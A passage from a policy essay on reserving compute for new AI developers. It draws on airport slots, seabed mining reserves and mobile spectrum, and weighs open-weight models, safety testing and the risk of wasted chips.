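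The European airport rule has the opposite problem, because the airlines it helps have little room to grow. An airline with two daily return flights holds four slots, two for each return flight, and can't ask for more as a newcomer, except on some European routes. Airlines that use a series of slots at least 80% of the time keep it the next year, so busy airports have few slots to give away. London Heathrow operated under the rule for decades, and Britain kept it after leaving the EU, yet the owner of British Airways still holds about half the slots there.

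Even a large number of slots does not guarantee a new airline's success. When that owner bought the airline BMI in 2012, the European Commission made it release slots to competitors. Virgin Atlantic used some of them to start a domestic airline, Little Red. Its planes were less than 40% full in 2013, and it closed in 2015.

A company from a rich country that wants to explore the seabed for minerals must survey an area big enough for two mines and divide it into halves of equal estimated value. The International Seabed Authority then chooses which half to reserve for developing countries. The applicant has good reason to divide fairly because it doesn't know which half it will keep. A government could use the same method for compute by making a cloud company split new capacity into two equal bundles and letting a public agency choose which one to reserve.

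The method protects the quality of the reserved half but does not determine who profits from it. In 2011 a company sponsored by Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, won exploration rights to roughly 75,000 square kilometres of reserved seabed. A company sponsored by Tonga won rights to a similar area in 2012. By 2020 one Canadian firm, now called The Metals Company, owned both companies. In 2025 it applied to the US government for permission to mine, bypassing the authority that had reserved the areas.

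### Who would qualify in AI, and for how long

Canada's test would work badly in AI. Meta had 8% of business spending on model access in 2025, according to market shares cited by Ramzanali and Rajan. Under a 10% limit it would have counted as a newcomer, even though it is one of the five largest owners of AI compute. A test based on owning chips would also count OpenAI and Anthropic as newcomers, because they rent theirs. A company should count as a newcomer only if it falls below a limit on every measure that matters, including revenue, compute used and money raised.

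Start-ups acting as fronts for large companies would be harder to spot in AI than in mobile telephony, because large companies already have stakes in most promising developers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in Anthropic. A rule against any such investment would exclude almost every developer with enough money to compete. A regulator would do better to check who controls a developer, as the FCC did with Dish, and who benefits from its reserved chips. If a cloud company can appoint a start-up's managers or has an exclusive right to sell its model, the start-up's reserved chips are really helping the cloud company.

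Windsurf also shows how an established developer could get around any limit on resale. Google hired Windsurf's leaders and licensed its technology without buying the company. An established developer could do the same to a protected entrant, which would keep its reserved chips but lose the staff who know how to use them. The agreement should therefore end, and perhaps require repayment, if most of the technical staff move to an established company together.

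Five years was a reasonable time to build a mobile network, but it would be very long in AI, where the best models can go out of date in months. Two or three years would give an entrant time for several attempts at training, and it should get another year only if it had attracted paying customers. Support should also shrink gradually, so that entrants don't lose out by growing, as airlines can. If an entrant lost one reserved chip for every two it bought, it would still gain from growing. One that started with 5,000 reserved chips would have none left once it had bought 10,000 of its own.

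Quebecor's survival suggests that new AI developers will need more than chips to survive. A company that already sells software to hospitals or factories has customers for its first model, while a new laboratory has to find them after using its allocation. If only firms with existing businesses were chosen, more entrants would survive, but the rule would exclude any developer that starts as OpenAI did in 2015, as a non-profit without a product.

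### Whether open-weight models already keep entry possible

A company that wants to sell an AI product may not need protection if it can download a good model and run it on its own machines, because no supplier can then cut off the model. According to 凤凰网科技's *抢伙伴业务、倡导封闭AI生态，硅谷掀起反Anthropic风潮* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, some start-ups moved to cheaper models after Anthropic launched products that competed with its customers', such as Claude Design, which some people saw as aimed at Anthropic's partner Figma. The threat of losing customers can restrain a supplier faster than a regulator could.

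Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in a manifesto on 10 August 2026 that the biggest risk from AI is that one company or government gains too much control over it, as Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports. He called the idea that safety requires "an extreme concentration of power" inherently problematic, according to Griffin and Wagner's *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (2026). Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, the same day and promised to release the parameters of its stronger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

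Goodman replied that Zuckerberg had left out the main source of private power, the chips that open models still run on. Meta is one of the five companies that own most of these chips. The manifesto says compute will always be finite but lets technology companies decide how to share it. A start-up could then get Meta's model for free but still have to pay other hyperscalers for every request it served.

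Goodman's objection holds for companies that want to develop frontier models, but it is weaker for those that only want to use one. Such a company can run an open-weight model on modest amounts of compute rented from many suppliers and move it between them, which it cannot do with Claude or GPT. Open-weight models lag the frontier by about three months, but that would matter little to most of the company's customers.

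Open release also depends on developers' willingness to continue it. Meta is behind the leading developers and gains when their models lose value, so it could stop releasing its own models openly if it caught up. Some licences also impose conditions. Ramzanali and Rajan point out that Meta has required the biggest users of its Llama models to sign separate agreements, which it could use to discriminate between them.

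Governments could also close the route. In July, when Washington was considering limits on open-weight models, Nvidia organised an open letter defending them. Masnick (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that OpenAI and Google signed a few days late and Anthropic did not sign. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that the company had never advocated a ban. It wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and action against chip smuggling and "industrial-scale distillation" (training a model on huge numbers of another model's outputs). The programmer Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, says this is effectively a ban.

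How the tests would affect open models depends on how they work. Kevin Bryan, a University of Toronto economist quoted in the Chinese summary, says that people remove an open model's safeguards as soon as it is released and that nobody can then recall it. If examiners tested open models without safeguards and closed ones with them, the most capable open models could fail while equally capable closed models passed. There is a sound reason to test them differently, since users cannot remove a closed model's safeguards as easily, but doing so would reserve the most powerful models for companies that keep them closed.

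Limits on distillation would mostly hold back followers, since the leader has no better model to copy. Developers have a fair claim against someone who uses thousands of fake accounts to copy their work. But distillation is one of the cheapest ways to catch up, so a government that restricted it would have a stronger reason to help entrants in other ways.

### Wasted chips and careless developers

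Protecting newcomers can waste scarce resources. NextWave's spectrum went unused while other companies were willing to pay billions for it. Rules against hoarding can also cause waste. In December 2021 Lufthansa said it would run 18,000 unnecessary flights that winter to keep its airport slots. A start-up that would lose any chips it left unused might likewise run pointless jobs to keep them.

Idle chips are a bigger loss than idle spectrum because they go out of date, but they are easier to lend. A cloud company can rent out an unused chip overnight and return it to the entrant in the morning. Suppose it reserves 5,000 of its 100,000 chips for entrants at the normal price of $2 an hour, and entrants use only 60% of the reserved hours. If it rents out the rest at half price, it loses about $17.5 million a year, or 1% of the site's potential revenue of $1.75 billion. Entrants should be free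 to hand back hours without losing their claim to later ones, so that they have no reason to run pointless jobs just to protect that claim.

The larger waste would come from giving chips to a company that keeps them busy but uses them badly. Lending out spare hours would not help with that, but releasing the reserve in stages would, if each stage depended on an independent test of the entrant's latest model. The price cuts in Canada also show that an entrant can justify its cost by benefiting customers who never buy from it.

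The safety objection is more serious. Adding another contender could make the race more dangerous, as a joint project between countries could, and an entrant whose protection ends after two years would have particular reason to hurry. Duties to supply customers on equal terms pose a smaller safety risk, since a supplier that fears a lawsuit may hesitate to cut off a suspicious customer.

Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, replies that keeping AI in a few companies is dangerous in itself. He says that medicine and aviation became safer because many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He wants a research commons with frontier-scale computing power and access to the best models. But aviation also became safer through strict licensing of aircraft and pilots, so it supports having many independent critics more than many independent builders. Outside researchers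 could do much of this checking if they had access to existing models and enough compute to study them.

A new developer becomes more dangerous as it nears the frontier. Once it gets close, it should have to pass the same outside tests as the leaders before it receives its next stage of reserved compute. If it failed, the government could suspend its access to its reserved chips within hours, which would be much harder to do to a company that owned its data centres.
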